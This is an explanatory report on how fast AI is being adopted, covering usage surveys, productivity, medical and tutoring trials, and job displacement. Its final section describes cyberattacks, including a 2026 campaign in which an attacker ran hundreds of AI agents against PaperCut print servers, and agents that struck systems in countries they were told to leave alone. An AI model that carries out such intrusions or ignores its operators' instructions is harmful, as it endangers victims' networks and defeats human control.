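In *Human Purpose in Peril*, Rainie and Anderson (2026) found that 65% of adults had used a language model in the past week, but only 18% said AI already heavily influenced their daily routine. Another 45% expected it to do so within five years. Among users, 39% thought they were becoming too dependent on AI for answers.

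### Wide but shallow

Individual jobs show the same mixture of wide and shallow use. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked workers which of the ten most important tasks in their occupation they did and which they used AI for. In about four out of five occupations, at least a fifth of workers used AI. But for every task, at most 70% of the people who did it used AI for it.

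People with the same job title therefore include both keen users and those who never use AI. Education, age and sex explained little of the difference. Experience explained more, since people who had used AI for at least six months applied it to more of their tasks. If learning to use AI is mostly a one-off effort, use will probably deepen even if the models stop improving.

In Equitable Growth's summary of the research (2026), AI use was near its highest among information security analysts, who protect computer networks, at 85%. At the low end, it was 17% among medical secretaries, although a standard measure of what AI can do predicted 61%, and 10% among licensed practical nurses. Workers also used AI to prescribe treatments less than such measures predicted. Privacy rules and the consequences of errors probably explain much of this, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. These findings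 also suggest some caution about the claim that three quarters of doctors rely on ChatGPT for clinical decisions.

### Counting businesses

The results of business surveys depend heavily on what they count. Allen compares the Census Bureau's finding that 18% of firms used AI at the end of 2025 with a Federal Reserve survey in which 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used it. Both can be roughly right because firms with at least 250 employees adopt AI more often and employ 56% of American workers, though they make up less than 1% of firms. The 78% is best read as an upper limit on how many people have access to AI at work. A bank receptionist who never uses AI counts towards it if the bank's analysts do.

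The Census figures also show that AI has spread unevenly. Willison (2026) found in *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* that an average of 41% of firms with 250 or more employees used AI in the six surveys up to early October 2026, compared with 23% of firms with one to four. Kent Applied put the share in health care and social assistance at 28%, slightly higher than in business as a whole, although the sector includes small practices as well as hospitals.

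Firms have adopted AI somewhat faster than they expected. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* reports that firms' answers in the spring implied about 22% would be using AI by the autumn, and nearly 25% were. But 57% of the firms that used AI used it in three or fewer business functions, most often sales and marketing. Only about a tenth of the businesses contacted for the survey replied, so these figures are less precise than they appear.

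The next figures may be harder to interpret. Since 19 October 2026, the Bureau has asked firms whether they use "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this used to be called AI, to comply with an executive order. A plumber who would report using AI for invoices may hesitate to answer yes to the new wording.

None of these surveys is designed to capture the heaviest use. A company that runs thousands of AI agents around the clock counts as one adopter, as does a bakery that asks a chatbot for a slogan. Household surveys miss the agents because no person is using them. Spending would capture this use better. The AI Futures Project calls willingness to pay perhaps the simplest measure of how much AI matters to its users, and says it has been growing at a historic pace. Allen suggests tracking the price and quantity of tokens, the small chunks of text by which developers often charge for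 AI. He thinks a few activities, such as software engineering, might account for enough tokens to justify the industry's investment. That concentration would fit the AI Futures Project's argument, because people who can build more AI would account for much of the most intensive use. Spending is also an imperfect measure, because free use can matter a great deal and expensive use can be a waste.

### Use that bypasses the employer

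People can use AI at work even if their employer hasn't adopted it, which security specialists call "shadow AI". Help Net Security's *Shadow AI risks deepen as 31% of users get no employer training* reports a global survey for the computer maker Lenovo, in which between a fifth and a third of 6,000 employees of large organisations used AI outside the IT department's control. *Shadow AI use surges as staff trade security for speed* (Williams, 2026) reports a higher figure from the security company BlackFog, with 49% of 2,000 British and American employees using tools their employer had not approved. BlackFog has a commercial interest in the problem, and its sample probably overstates how common shadow AI is, because 86% of respondents used AI weekly, more than twice the share in the American household survey.

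Thomson Reuters explains that government agencies often take a long time to approve new software, while free consumer tools are available immediately. Longer approval times make it more tempting to use those tools without approval.

Allen doubts that shadow AI still explains much of the difference between surveys of workers and surveys of firms, since so many executives now report that their firms use AI. But a firm can approve one tool for its marketing team while its accountants paste spreadsheets into another that it hasn't approved. Surveys count such a firm as an adopter, even though it has no control over much of its employees' AI use.

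Individual use brings some benefits and some risks early. A nurse who asks a chatbot to explain a rare disease learns something straight away, but may also give the chatbot a patient's details. The hospital gains much less, because it can't test a tool it doesn't know about, warn other staff about its errors, or redesign a ward around it. The high figure for security analysts has the same limitation. An analyst can ask a model to explain a suspicious log entry without anyone's permission, but needs the organisation's consent before letting an AI system repair the network.

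### The case that adoption is ordinary

In *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, Lee Vinsel (2026), a scholar of technology, calls the pattern of adoption so far "totally normal, and boring even". Sociologists have long described adoption as a matter of information and learning. A few enthusiasts show what a tool can do, others try it, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. Hype encourages experiments, but people trust their own experience more and abandon what doesn't work. Vinsel still considers it established that the tools are useful for historical research.

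The findings on experience fit this description well, but Vinsel gives no figures on use and deliberately focuses more on everyday life and ordinary organisations than on Silicon Valley's leaders. The AI Futures Project thinks those leaders matter most. Even if historians took up AI in an ordinary way, a laboratory could be using it to design the next model.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about AI from inside the industry, came to a similar view after a few weeks away for a wedding. *When will average people feel AI's impact?* (Lambert, 2026) calls AI "a rounding error in everyday life". Lambert says it has hardly touched family, food, transport or entertainment, and used it in those weeks only for searches and creative work such as a seating chart. Earlier industrial revolutions gave people cheaper clothes, indoor plumbing and bicycles, but AI's benefits may be too indirect for people to notice,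 as when a family doctor prescribes a drug that AI helped to discover.

This is one person's impression, and a near-daily user might describe things differently. But Lambert also thinks AI already is, or soon will be, as fundamental as electricity for knowledge work, which makes up about half of the American economy. Lambert expects the wider change to take around fifty years and worries that a technology that mainly serves an elite for so long will provoke a backlash. In this view, diffusion is slow overall, but some people have already reorganised their work while others are barely affected.

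### What comes last

Vinsel and the AI Futures Project can both be right, because they describe different adopters. Laboratories adopt AI almost as soon as they build it. Individuals adopt it when they find a use for it, with or without permission. Institutions take years, and often still confine it to a few functions.

If a laboratory builds a model that is excellent at finding flaws in software, its own engineers can use it the same day. Once the model is on sale, curious students and thieves can use it within a week, long before most hospitals do. In terms of the exposure window, the attackers' lag is about as long as an individual's, while the defenders' lag is as long as an institution's.

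Benefits also differ in whether they depend on institutions changing. A patient can use AI to get a clear explanation of a diagnosis tonight, but shorter waiting lists require the hospital to change how it schedules staff, operating rooms and beds. Some harms depend on such changes too. An employer can't replace a department with AI until it has reorganised the work, so mass unemployment would probably come later than a wave of fraud.

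Harm won't necessarily arrive before defences do, because software makers and cloud providers can protect slow institutions without waiting for them to act. Other defences require the institution itself to act. For example, a nurse can ask a chatbot about a suspicious email right away, but only the hospital can replace its twenty-year-old patient database.

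## What slow adoption costs in productivity, health and education

Keeping a twenty-year-old patient database harms a hospital even if nobody ever attacks it. Staff spend time hunting for records, and patients wait longer than they need to. These losses are harder to notice than an attack because they consist of improvements that never happened, but they can be estimated.

### The price of a slower ramp

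As an illustration with invented numbers, suppose full adoption of AI would raise a country's output by 10%, and output would otherwise stay the same. Adoption grows in a straight line, and the gain grows in proportion. If full adoption takes ten years, the country gains an average of 5% in each of those years and 10% in each of the next twenty. Over the thirty years, that adds up to 2.5 years' worth of today's output. If full adoption takes all thirty years, the gain averages 5% a year and adds up to 1.5 years' worth. The country therefore loses one year's worth of today's output by adopting more slowly.

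For a final gain G, a period of H years, a wait of s years before adoption starts and a ramp of T years, the total is

extra output = G × (H − s − T/2)

as long as the ramp finishes within the period.

| Path over 30 years | Wait s | Ramp T | Final gain G | Extra output, in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick adoption | 0 | 10 | 10% | 2.5 |
| Slow adoption | 0 | 30 | 10% | 1.5 |
| Late start, then quick adoption | 10 | 10 | 10% | 1.5 |
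| Quick but careless adoption | 0 | 10 | 6% | 1.5 |

Starting a year later loses the country twice as much as adding a year to the ramp, because the country already gets part of the gain during a slow ramp. The last row shows that if rushing leads firms to use AI badly, and their eventual gain is 6% instead of 10%, they lose everything they gained by being quick.

### Paying first and gaining later

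The straight line in the illustration is more favourable than most firms' experience. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson described a "productivity J-curve", in which a firm that adopts a general-purpose technology becomes less productive at first, at least on paper, and more productive only later. Factory owners who tore out their shafts and belts to make full use of electricity had to pay for the new layout before it earned them anything.

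A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year. For two years, ten of them stop their usual work to redesign the firm's procedures around AI and train everyone else, and output falls to 90 units a year. When they return to their jobs, it rises to 115. The firm recovers the 20 units it lost within sixteen months and stays ahead after that.

Part of the dip comes from accounting. The ten employees produced a better way of working, but accountants record their wages as a cost and seldom record the new procedures as an asset. Measured productivity is therefore too low while firms are reorganising and too high later, when some of the output comes from these unrecorded assets.

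Disappointing figures are consistent with a J-curve, but they are equally consistent with a technology that isn't worth its cost. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, wrote in February 2026 that there might be a J-curve for AI, then added "Maybe not" (Fortune, 2026).

One test of the J-curve is whether firms are paying the early costs of redesigning their work. *The paradox at the core of the AI revolution* (Gordon, 2026), a commentary by Ming Lu of the investment firm KKR, cites a survey by the consultancy McKinsey in which 88% of organisations used AI in at least one function, but only 21% of those had redesigned their workflows from end to end. Only 6% of organisations said AI had affected their operating profit by more than 5%, the same share as in 2025, and they were three times as likely as the others to have redesigned their workflows. Well-managed firms may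 be better at both redesigning work and making money, so the survey doesn't prove that redesign raises profits. But it suggests that most firms have added AI to their old procedures without starting the expensive redesign, and so are not at the bottom of a J-curve.

### From code to software that people use

Software companies adopted AI earlier and more thoroughly than most, so their experience suggests what other firms might gain. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a mid-sized company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a target of doubling the number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per engineer within a year. The company set no limit on what developers could spend on AI tools. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44 pull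 requests a month, up from 21.

AI probably accounts for only part of that increase. He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with the change over the same months among fellow developers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output by 46%. Two methods that compare adopters only with developers who had not yet adopted AI gave average effects of about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. He and colleagues think these methods understate a benefit that grows with use. The heaviest users roughly tripled their output and light users gained nothing, but this may partly be because productive developers find more to do with AI.

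Output did not visibly dip at the start, although the J-curve predicts that it would. It rose by about 12% when a developer began to use AI. In collections of code that the company had started since 2022, AI raised output by 44%. In older ones the estimate was 12%, too imprecise to rule out no effect. The newer code also used more modern technology, which may explain some of the gap. A bank or hospital whose systems date from the 1990s would probably gain less than a young software firm.

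The additional code also doubled the number of pull requests per reviewer, and the company coped mainly by letting AI review the code. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, though some faults take longer to appear. Monthly spending on the main AI tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer in nine months. The study had a count of the changes but no measure of their value to customers.

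*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measured how much finished software developers released as well as their coding activity. It used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who used all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, recorded 180% more commits (small sets of code changes), worked on 50% more projects and published 30% more releases (finished versions that users can install).

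Comparing 180% with 30% slightly exaggerates how much of the gain is lost between commits and releases. Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, notes that the researchers did not calculate an effect on releases for the agents that work alone, because they cannot publish a release directly. For the other two kinds of tool, the fair comparison is between 140% more commits and 30% more releases, which is still a steep drop.

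Demirer and colleagues explain it by the human work that remains, such as reviewing code and deciding what is ready to publish. They estimate how easily AI output can stand in for this work with a number called the elasticity of substitution. At zero, the two are like left and right shoes, and more of one is useless without the other. The higher the number, the more easily one replaces the other. Their estimate is 0.25, which is low. To see what it implies, imagine a single stage of production in which AI output A and human effort H matter equally:

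Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3)

The exponent −3 follows from an elasticity of 0.25. The example assumes equal weights on A and H, and A, H and output Y all start at 1. Doubling A raises output by 21%, and multiplying A by ten raises output by 26%. Even an unlimited supply of AI output would add almost nothing more, so the firm would do better to speed up its reviewers.

Publishing more software also doesn't necessarily give people something they want. Demirer and colleagues examined four large app marketplaces. The number of new apps rose in several of them, but total use of new apps in the first three months after launch did not rise in any of the four. A growing share of new apps had almost no users. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to discover them, and the data don't show which. The marketplaces also leave out software that companies write for themselves, which could account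 for much of the benefit.

### Company profits and national statistics

If AI's gains shrink at each step between a programmer and a customer, the accounts of ordinary companies should show little so far. Slok's October 2026 note for Apollo, *No Signs of AI Payoff Outside the Tech Sector*, puts the financial payoff at those companies at zero. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *AI's boost to the U.S. economy is nearing its peak, Goldman says* that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker are rising at the seven largest technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of big American firms, but are flat at the other 493. Slok adds that these firms have begun to treat AI as a cost to control.

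AI may be helping these companies even though their margins are flat. When all the firms in an industry save money in the same way, competition tends to make them pass the savings on to customers. A bank that answers questions faster may also please its customers without earning more from them. But if AI raised output across the economy as much as its supporters expect, revenue per worker would be unlikely to stay flat for long.

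The official figures for the whole economy look better. The Bureau of Labor Statistics first estimated that American output per hour grew 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). Its 8 December revision, *Productivity and Costs* (2026), raised that figure to 2.4%. It also raised the annualized growth rate for the third quarter alone from 3.6% to 4.9%, the highest since 2020.

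It would be rash to credit AI with the recent growth in productivity. Productivity has grown by 2.3% a year since the end of 2019, three years before ChatGPT was released. That is well above the 1.5% of the previous business cycle but close to the average of 2.2% since 1947. Output per hour also rises when companies buy more equipment, and they have been spending heavily on data centres. Slok prefers a measure from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco that adjusts for additional equipment and for how intensively firms use what they have, and finds no sign of an AI effect in it.

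AI's effect on productivity may be too small to see. By American workers' estimates, the share of working hours that AI saves them grew by 0.6 percentage points in a little under two years. Even if they turned every saved minute into output, that would add only about a third of a percentage point to annual productivity growth. The Bureau's revision changed the annual growth figure by almost as much.

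Lichtenberg reports that Jan Hatzius, chief economist of the investment bank Goldman Sachs, expects AI investment to eventually raise productivity and profits. Slok doubts that ordinary companies will find it easy to turn cheap intelligence into revenue, because business depends mostly on judgement. Slow adoption is costing these companies money now if Hatzius is right, but less than the technology's abilities suggest if Slok is right.

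### A correct diagnosis and a healthier patient

The gap between what AI can do in a test and what people get from it is even wider in medicine. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) presents a Microsoft study published in *Science* in October 2026. In the study, Microsoft's MAI-DxO system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before settling on a diagnosis. The system correctly diagnosed 83% of very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, compared with 36% for the physicians, who could consult reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians scored 47%.

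To illustrate what these large differences could mean for patients, suppose a region has 1,000 emergency patients a year whose illnesses are as hard to identify as those in the second group of cases. At the rates in the study, the system would diagnose 330 more of these patients correctly than the physicians would. If a correct diagnosis changes the treatment for half of those 330, and the new treatment works for half of those who receive it, about 80 people a year are better off. A five-year delay would deny that benefit to about 400 people. The rates of correct diagnosis come from the study, but the other numbers are invented.

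The calculation assumes that MAI-DxO would do as well on a ward as in a simulation. Simulated patients answer every question and get test results at once, while real patients may be confused, leave out the important symptom or wait three weeks for a scan. If the system lost half of its advantage in real use, as Epic's sepsis tool did, 40 people a year would benefit. A hospital would also probably give the system to its doctors instead of replacing them, so the result would depend on whether they accepted its good advice and rejected the bad.

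Some of the time a hospital takes is well spent, because a year of testing a tool on its own patients can reveal that it doesn't work there. But slow adoption also includes time when the proposal is sitting in a committee's inbox, which teaches the hospital nothing. Slok expects these delays to be long in regulated industries like health care and banking, where firms have to overhaul their procedures and protect people's privacy, according to The Decoder's *Apollo economist warns AI profit gains outside tech could take "well beyond"...*.

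### Three trials of AI tutors

Three randomised trials of AI tutors for students, reported in 2026, had mixed results. Two of them express the effect in standard deviations, which measure how widely students' results vary. A gain of 0.26 standard deviations would move a student from the middle of the class to ahead of about 60% of classmates.

| Where | How students used the tutor | Result |
|---|---|---|
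| Schools in Sierra Leone | Eight weeks of sessions led by teachers | Maths scores up 0.26 standard deviations |
| 18 middle schools in Tennessee | As part of Khan Academy, a learning website; students seldom used it | Small gains, much like those from the website without AI |
| A US university, 30 instructors | Built into the course | Final grades down 0.37 standard deviations |

Google DeepMind's *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone* (2026) equates the gain from an AI tutor with more than a year of typical progress. At that rate, students would miss a lot of learning for every year they went without it. Oreopoulos and Low's *One Click Away* (2026) reports that students in Tennessee hardly used their AI tutor, so a delay would have made almost no difference to them. A delay would have helped the university students in *The Effects of Course-Integrated AI Tutoring* (2026).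 Liu and colleagues compared sections of the same course and found that access to the tutor lowered grades enough to move a student from the middle of the class to behind nearly two thirds of it.

The three trials are consistent with AI tutors working when a teacher is in charge, but they also differ in the students' ages, the subjects, the software and what the students would have had otherwise, so they cannot show which of these differences mattered. They do show that "adopting AI tutors" is too vague a description for a single estimate of the loss from delay. In the formula for the ramp, the final gain G was positive in Sierra Leone, close to zero in Tennessee and negative at the university. Where G is negative, faster adoption does more harm.

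Grades may also overstate or understate how much students learn. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) cites research suggesting that people who learn to program with AI may depend on it and perform worse when it is taken away. A school could see better homework for years before anyone noticed that students had learned less. Trials that test students without AI, and test them again a year later, would be a better way to find out than faster adoption.

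### What slowness gives workers

A slow transition benefits people whose jobs AI can do, and output figures don't count that benefit. In an occupation where people work for forty years and their ages are evenly spread, half the workers will retire within twenty years. If the occupation shrinks by half over that time, nobody has to be dismissed, provided that employers hire nobody new. If it shrinks by half in five years, only an eighth of the workers will retire, and three eighths will have to find other work. The slower change still shuts out young people, but they have not yet trained for the job and can more easily choose another.

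Economies have been through something like slow AI diffusion before. The share of British workers in farming and mining fell from more than 14% in 1920 to almost 1% in 2016, according to the Irish Times column *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* In many occupations that declined gradually, older people retired and younger people did not join. The column contrasts this with the "China shock", in which competition from Chinese imports hit American textile workers faster than they could move to other jobs. Some exposed places lost jobs and wages for more than a decade.

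Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too Fast to Adjust*, turns this intuition into a model. Two economies eventually automate the same share of jobs, and one gets there faster. Automation follows the same S-shaped curve as hybrid corn:

da/dt = κ × a × (1 − a)

Here a is the share of the eventual automation that has already happened, and κ sets the speed. If automation will eventually displace a share D of workers, the share who lose their jobs in the worst year is about D × κ/4. Suppose D is 20% whatever the speed. With κ = 0.2, most of the change takes about twenty years, and 1% of workers lose their jobs in the worst year. With κ = 0.8, it takes about five years, and 4% lose them in the worst year.

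Displaced workers then try to retrain. Each year some succeed, at a rate that depends on the quality of the country's training system, and others give up looking for work. People are more likely to give up when workers are displaced faster than the system can place them, or when wages in the jobs they are training for fall as more retrained workers compete for them. In the model, those who give up never return, so even a temporary surge in displacement leaves some people permanently out of work.

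In one of Levy Yeyati's worked examples, the slower economy ends up with 91.5% of its working-age population in jobs that AI cannot do, and the faster one with 83.5%. Those who still have jobs in the faster economy earn more because fewer people compete with them. Judged by wages alone, the faster economy would seem to have managed the change better.

Levy Yeyati concludes that there is a best speed for automation, and that companies will exceed it. A company that automates a department saves the wages, while everybody else faces the longer queue that its former employees create. The best speed is higher in a country with a better training system, or where new kinds of jobs appear quickly, because it can automate faster without driving people out of work for good. Slowing AI and improving training can both protect workers, but only improving training lets patients and customers have the benefits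 sooner.

As Levy Yeyati acknowledges, the model overstates the case for slowing down, because its basic version leaves out the extra demand for workers that higher output creates. Nobody has yet tested it on data about AI. Its most doubtful assumption may be that displaced workers all end up in the same queue. Companies can keep their own staff out of the queue by retraining them, and many seem to be doing so. Slok (2026), in *AI Is Retraining Workers, Not Replacing Them*, cites an August survey by the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. Among firms that used AI, 34% in services and 22% in manufacturing were retraining staff, while 4% in services and none in manufacturing reported layoffs.

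The New York survey may not describe the next few years. Lichtenberg reports that Goldman Sachs finds that, outside manufacturing, employment growth now tends to be slower and unemployment higher in American industries where more firms use AI. This correlation doesn't show that AI is the cause. Firms can also cut jobs without layoffs by not replacing people who leave, which the survey's layoff figure would miss.

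### Who pays for the wait

Delay often benefits some people at the expense of others. In the ramp illustration, slow adoption cost one year's output over thirty years, or about 3% of output a year. If the loss were spread evenly over the population, it would be noticeable but bearable. A fast transition might impose a much larger loss on a small group. A 55-year-old textile worker who never works again, for example, loses most of their income. Many people would accept slightly lower incomes for everyone to prevent that, though a government could also let AI spread and compensate the worker.

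Delay also hurts some people more than others. A worker who gets a useful tool ten years late can still use it for the rest of their career, but a patient who dies of an undiagnosed illness gets nothing from the system the hospital installs the following year. A girl in Sierra Leone who leaves school before the AI tutor arrives doesn't get those eight weeks back. Old and sick people therefore lose the most when medical tools are late. Places with few doctors and teachers may lose a great deal too, because the alternative to an AI system there is often no specialist.

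It is uncertain whether poorer countries will have to wait longer for AI's benefits. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026), which covers more than 30 million code contributions by 160,000 developers, warns that uneven use could widen gaps in skill and income. It estimates that AI writes 29% of new Python functions in the United States, but describes the American lead over other countries as modest and shrinking. Programmers everywhere can adopt AI by themselves, so their experience is weak evidence about hospitals or schools that need money and reliable electricity first.

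Slow adoption would also cost investors, who have paid for data centres and shares on the assumption that ordinary companies will soon profit from AI. The Decoder reports that Slok expects many AI stocks to fall painfully if the gains take five years instead of five months. The fall would affect even people who own no shares, because rising AI stocks have encouraged wealthier Americans to spend. Goldman Sachs estimates that this added 0.4 percentage points to consumer spending growth over the past year.

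How much workers lose from slow adoption also depends on whether they would have shared in the gains. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, American workers received 52.7% of the output of businesses outside farming in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest share since its records began in 1947. AI may have little to do with that, but if the share keeps falling as AI spreads, company owners will get more of the benefit of fast adoption and employees will have less reason to want it.

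The Irish Times cites a poll in which 60% of registered American voters thought the use of AI was moving too quickly and 6% thought it was moving too slowly. The majority may be weighing the costs correctly, but people harmed by delay are less likely to report it in a poll, because a patient rarely finds out that an AI system would have caught their illness, while someone who loses a job to AI usually knows it.

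## Evidence on how fast attackers and defenders have adopted AI

Cyberattacks are better documented than missed diagnoses, because investigators can often date the warning, the first break-in and the repair. Those dates allow a rough test of the claim that attackers use AI while defenders are still catching up. An attack on printing software in the late summer of 2026 fits the claim well, but two flaws in the web language PHP that caused international alarm that October fit it only partly.

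### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut is a program that organisations use to track and charge for printing. On 27 August 2026 its maker warned of security flaws in the versions that customers run on their own servers. Four days later an attacker, probably Russian-speaking, began working on the flaws. GreyNoise, a security company that studies attackers by running sensors for them to attack, had been following one of this attacker's internet addresses since early July. It reconstructed the campaign almost minute by minute.

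| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 August | PaperCut publishes its warning |
| 31 August, 14:44 | The attacker sets up a workspace and downloads the warning and the fix |
| 31 August, 18:39 | First break-in, at a target in Australia |
| 31 August, 21:00 | Full control of that target's network |
| 1 September, 08:30 | The mass attack begins, with 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour |
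| 1 September, 23:12 | Last break-in of the day, with more than 223 systems compromised |
| 2 September, 15:45 | Last break-in that GreyNoise recorded |

By the end, the attacker had broken into at least 440 PaperCut systems in 48 countries. GreyNoise identified 395 of the organisations they belonged to, but could not identify the rest. Education accounted for 204 of the systems, or 46%, probably because so many schools and universities use PaperCut.

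Hundreds of AI agents carried out the mass attack. They ran in Codex, OpenAI's program for coding agents, but used a model from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that lets anyone download its models.

The attacker collected passwords or other credentials from 280 of the systems but took full control of the network at only 12 organisations. In many of the other cases the attacker had not yet tried to, so the low number doesn't show that most victims had further defences that held. Taking full control took between 5 and 144 minutes, and seven minutes at one American high school. At least one attempt failed because the target was behind a Cloudflare firewall, and GreyNoise concludes that ordinary security measures still help against AI agents.

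The four hours between starting work and the first break-in show how fast an attacker can move after adopting AI, not how long adoption takes, although that speed matters just as much to the victims. This attacker had been going after other products since July and reused a list of countries from earlier campaigns, so the AI tools may have been familiar too. Nobody knows how long the attacker took to learn them.

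The attacker told the agents to leave 28 countries alone, including Russia, China, Brazil and South Africa, but GreyNoise's count of victims includes 20 systems in eight of those countries. An agent that ignored a clear instruction in about one case out of 22 would be unusable on a hospital's network, yet the attacker still compromised 420 other systems. This supports the premise that attackers can work with tools too unreliable for defenders. The errors may still have put the attacker at risk, since criminals often avoid certain countries because they fear the police there.

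It is harder to say how much of this needed AI. Criminals had exploited PaperCut before, sometimes for extortion, and attackers have long used automatic tools to scan the internet for weak servers. GreyNoise had no comparable attacker without AI for comparison. AI probably made the biggest difference on the first afternoon, when the attacker used a published fix to build a working attack, and during the mass attack, when agents handled many different networks at once and repaired a fault in their own tools.

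Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, describes another attacker who also used a DeepSeek model as the main AI tool, for tasks including writing code and choosing targets. Security Today's *AI Used as Part of Sophisticated Espionage Campaign* (2025) covers an earlier operation against large technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, in which AI did most of the work but succeeded in only a small number of cases. A school's print server is a much easier target than a bank, so the increase from a few victims to hundreds between the two campaigns should not be read as a trend.

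### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Roughly 70% of websites use PHP. In 2024 outside auditors found a flaw in it, and PHP's security team could not agree on how to fix it. Every option risked breaking other software, few developers understood that part of the code, and nobody had shown that an attacker could use the flaw to take over a server. Work on a fix stalled and restarted for months, according to the PHP Foundation's account in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* (Greig, 2026).

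Whittaker (2026), in *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over*, reports that researchers at the security firm Calif used AI to help build working attacks from bugs that had seemed harmless. The PHP Foundation began to treat two flaws as serious in August 2026, after a review that involved AI companies. It then arranged for the largest web hosts to get the fix before the public announcement, so that much of the web would be protected before attackers learned of the flaws.

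In this case AI helped defenders first. The AI-assisted attack ended a disagreement that had kept a small, overworked team from acting for most of two years. AI did not help by finding the bugs, one of which a person had already found.

The secrecy did not quite last until the release on 21 October. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* attributes one leak to a person who did not know about the restrictions. The security company Chainguard also shipped fixes to its customers early, which its chief executive justified by citing reports that attackers were already exploiting the flaws. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, argues that those reports do not hold up and that the decision was wrong. The dispute is hard to settle because an early fix protects the customers who receive it but also gives attackers a hint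 about flaws that everyone else has yet to fix.

Amazon detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the release (Poireault, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Attempt Detected Four Days Before Disclosure*; Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). Although an attempt does not show that anyone broke in, it complicates OpenAI's statement that advanced AI had found the flaws before attackers did (Constantin, 2026, *PHP2Shell*). Whittaker thinks that some highly skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves.

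Exploitation attempts multiplied after the release. Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reports figures from Cloudflare's chief executive: thousands of attempts in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the next 45 minutes, hundreds of thousands within two hours, and millions by early the next day. Officials in Germany, the Netherlands and Japan had not seen any attempt succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cybersecurity agency admitted that the agency had planned for "a much faster track of the attackers".

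Attackers responded within minutes, but for days they mostly failed. According to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*, by 26 October attacks had worked against a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. That day, the American cybersecurity agency added both flaws to its list of flaws that attackers are known to use.

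Two days later, Corvin (2026) reported in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network* that hackers linked to China had used the flaws to compromise 24 firewalls in four countries and had breached a network with ties to the US government. OffSeq, a security company, also lists confirmed attacks on devices made by Palo Alto Networks. Firewall owners may not know that their devices contain PHP.

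By the evening of 28 October, the sensors behind GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had recorded 209,276 attempts from 414 addresses. Two succeeded, both from the same address and both against sensors that GreyNoise had left vulnerable on purpose. The first success came more than six and a half days after the announcement. About one attempt in 100,000 succeeded, but this rate is a poor guide to the danger to a particular website, because most attempts seem to have been crude and a competent attacker is more likely to succeed than the average one.

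Whittaker attributes the lack of a wave of break-ins to the early distribution of the fix and to luck, because the flaws were hard to exploit. Sanabria, a security specialist, wrote in late October that all the public attack code seemed to be broken, and that two research teams had kept their working versions private. Difficulty gives only temporary protection, however, and Constantin reports that a team at the start-up Tolmo built a working attack in less than a day. The gap between Tolmo and the thousands of failures fits the finding of Hughes and colleagues that most criminals use AI clumsily, and the warning that averages are a poor guide to the most capable group.

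As a precaution, Japanese banks and airlines took services offline, and companies and governments elsewhere temporarily shut down hundreds of websites. Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asks whether this was an overreaction. The number of break-ins is little help in answering that, because a server that was switched off or repaired in time isn't counted as a victim. The count would be similarly low whether the response prevented attacks or was unnecessary.

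### How long repairs take

The PHP developers published their fix within about two months of taking the flaws seriously. Many of the people who run PHP could only then start installing it. ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, reported in November 2026 that 45% of the IT service providers it surveyed took more than three months to patch critical systems. A clinic that pays such a company to look after its computers may therefore still wait months for an urgent fix.

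Attackers usually need much less time. On 17 July 2026 researchers disclosed a serious flaw in WordPress, the software behind a large share of the world's blogs and small websites. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* notes that tools for exploiting it were public within hours and that attackers started looking for vulnerable sites immediately. In a separate announcement, GreyNoise says more generally that the time from disclosure to exploitation has fallen from days to minutes. That is probably right for the fastest cases, but PaperCut's customers had four days before the first known break-in, and attackers took nearly a week to get into GreyNoise's own PHP sensors.

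We can now put some real figures into the exposure window defined earlier, w = max(0, d − a). We count both lags from the day of the public warning. The PaperCut attacker began the mass attack five days after the warning, so a = 5. For comparison, the last column uses an invented figure of 30 days for a slower attacker.

| The organisation installs the fix after | Window with a = 5 | Window with a = 30 |
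|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0 days | 0 days |
| 14 days | 9 days | 0 days |
| 90 days | 85 days | 60 days |

A provider among ENISA's slowest 45% would leave its customers exposed for at least 85 days to the faster attacker and at least 60 days to the slower one. The faster attack makes a bigger practical difference to an organisation that repairs its systems in two weeks, whose exposure rises from zero to nine days. Only about a third of British businesses had a policy of updating within two weeks.

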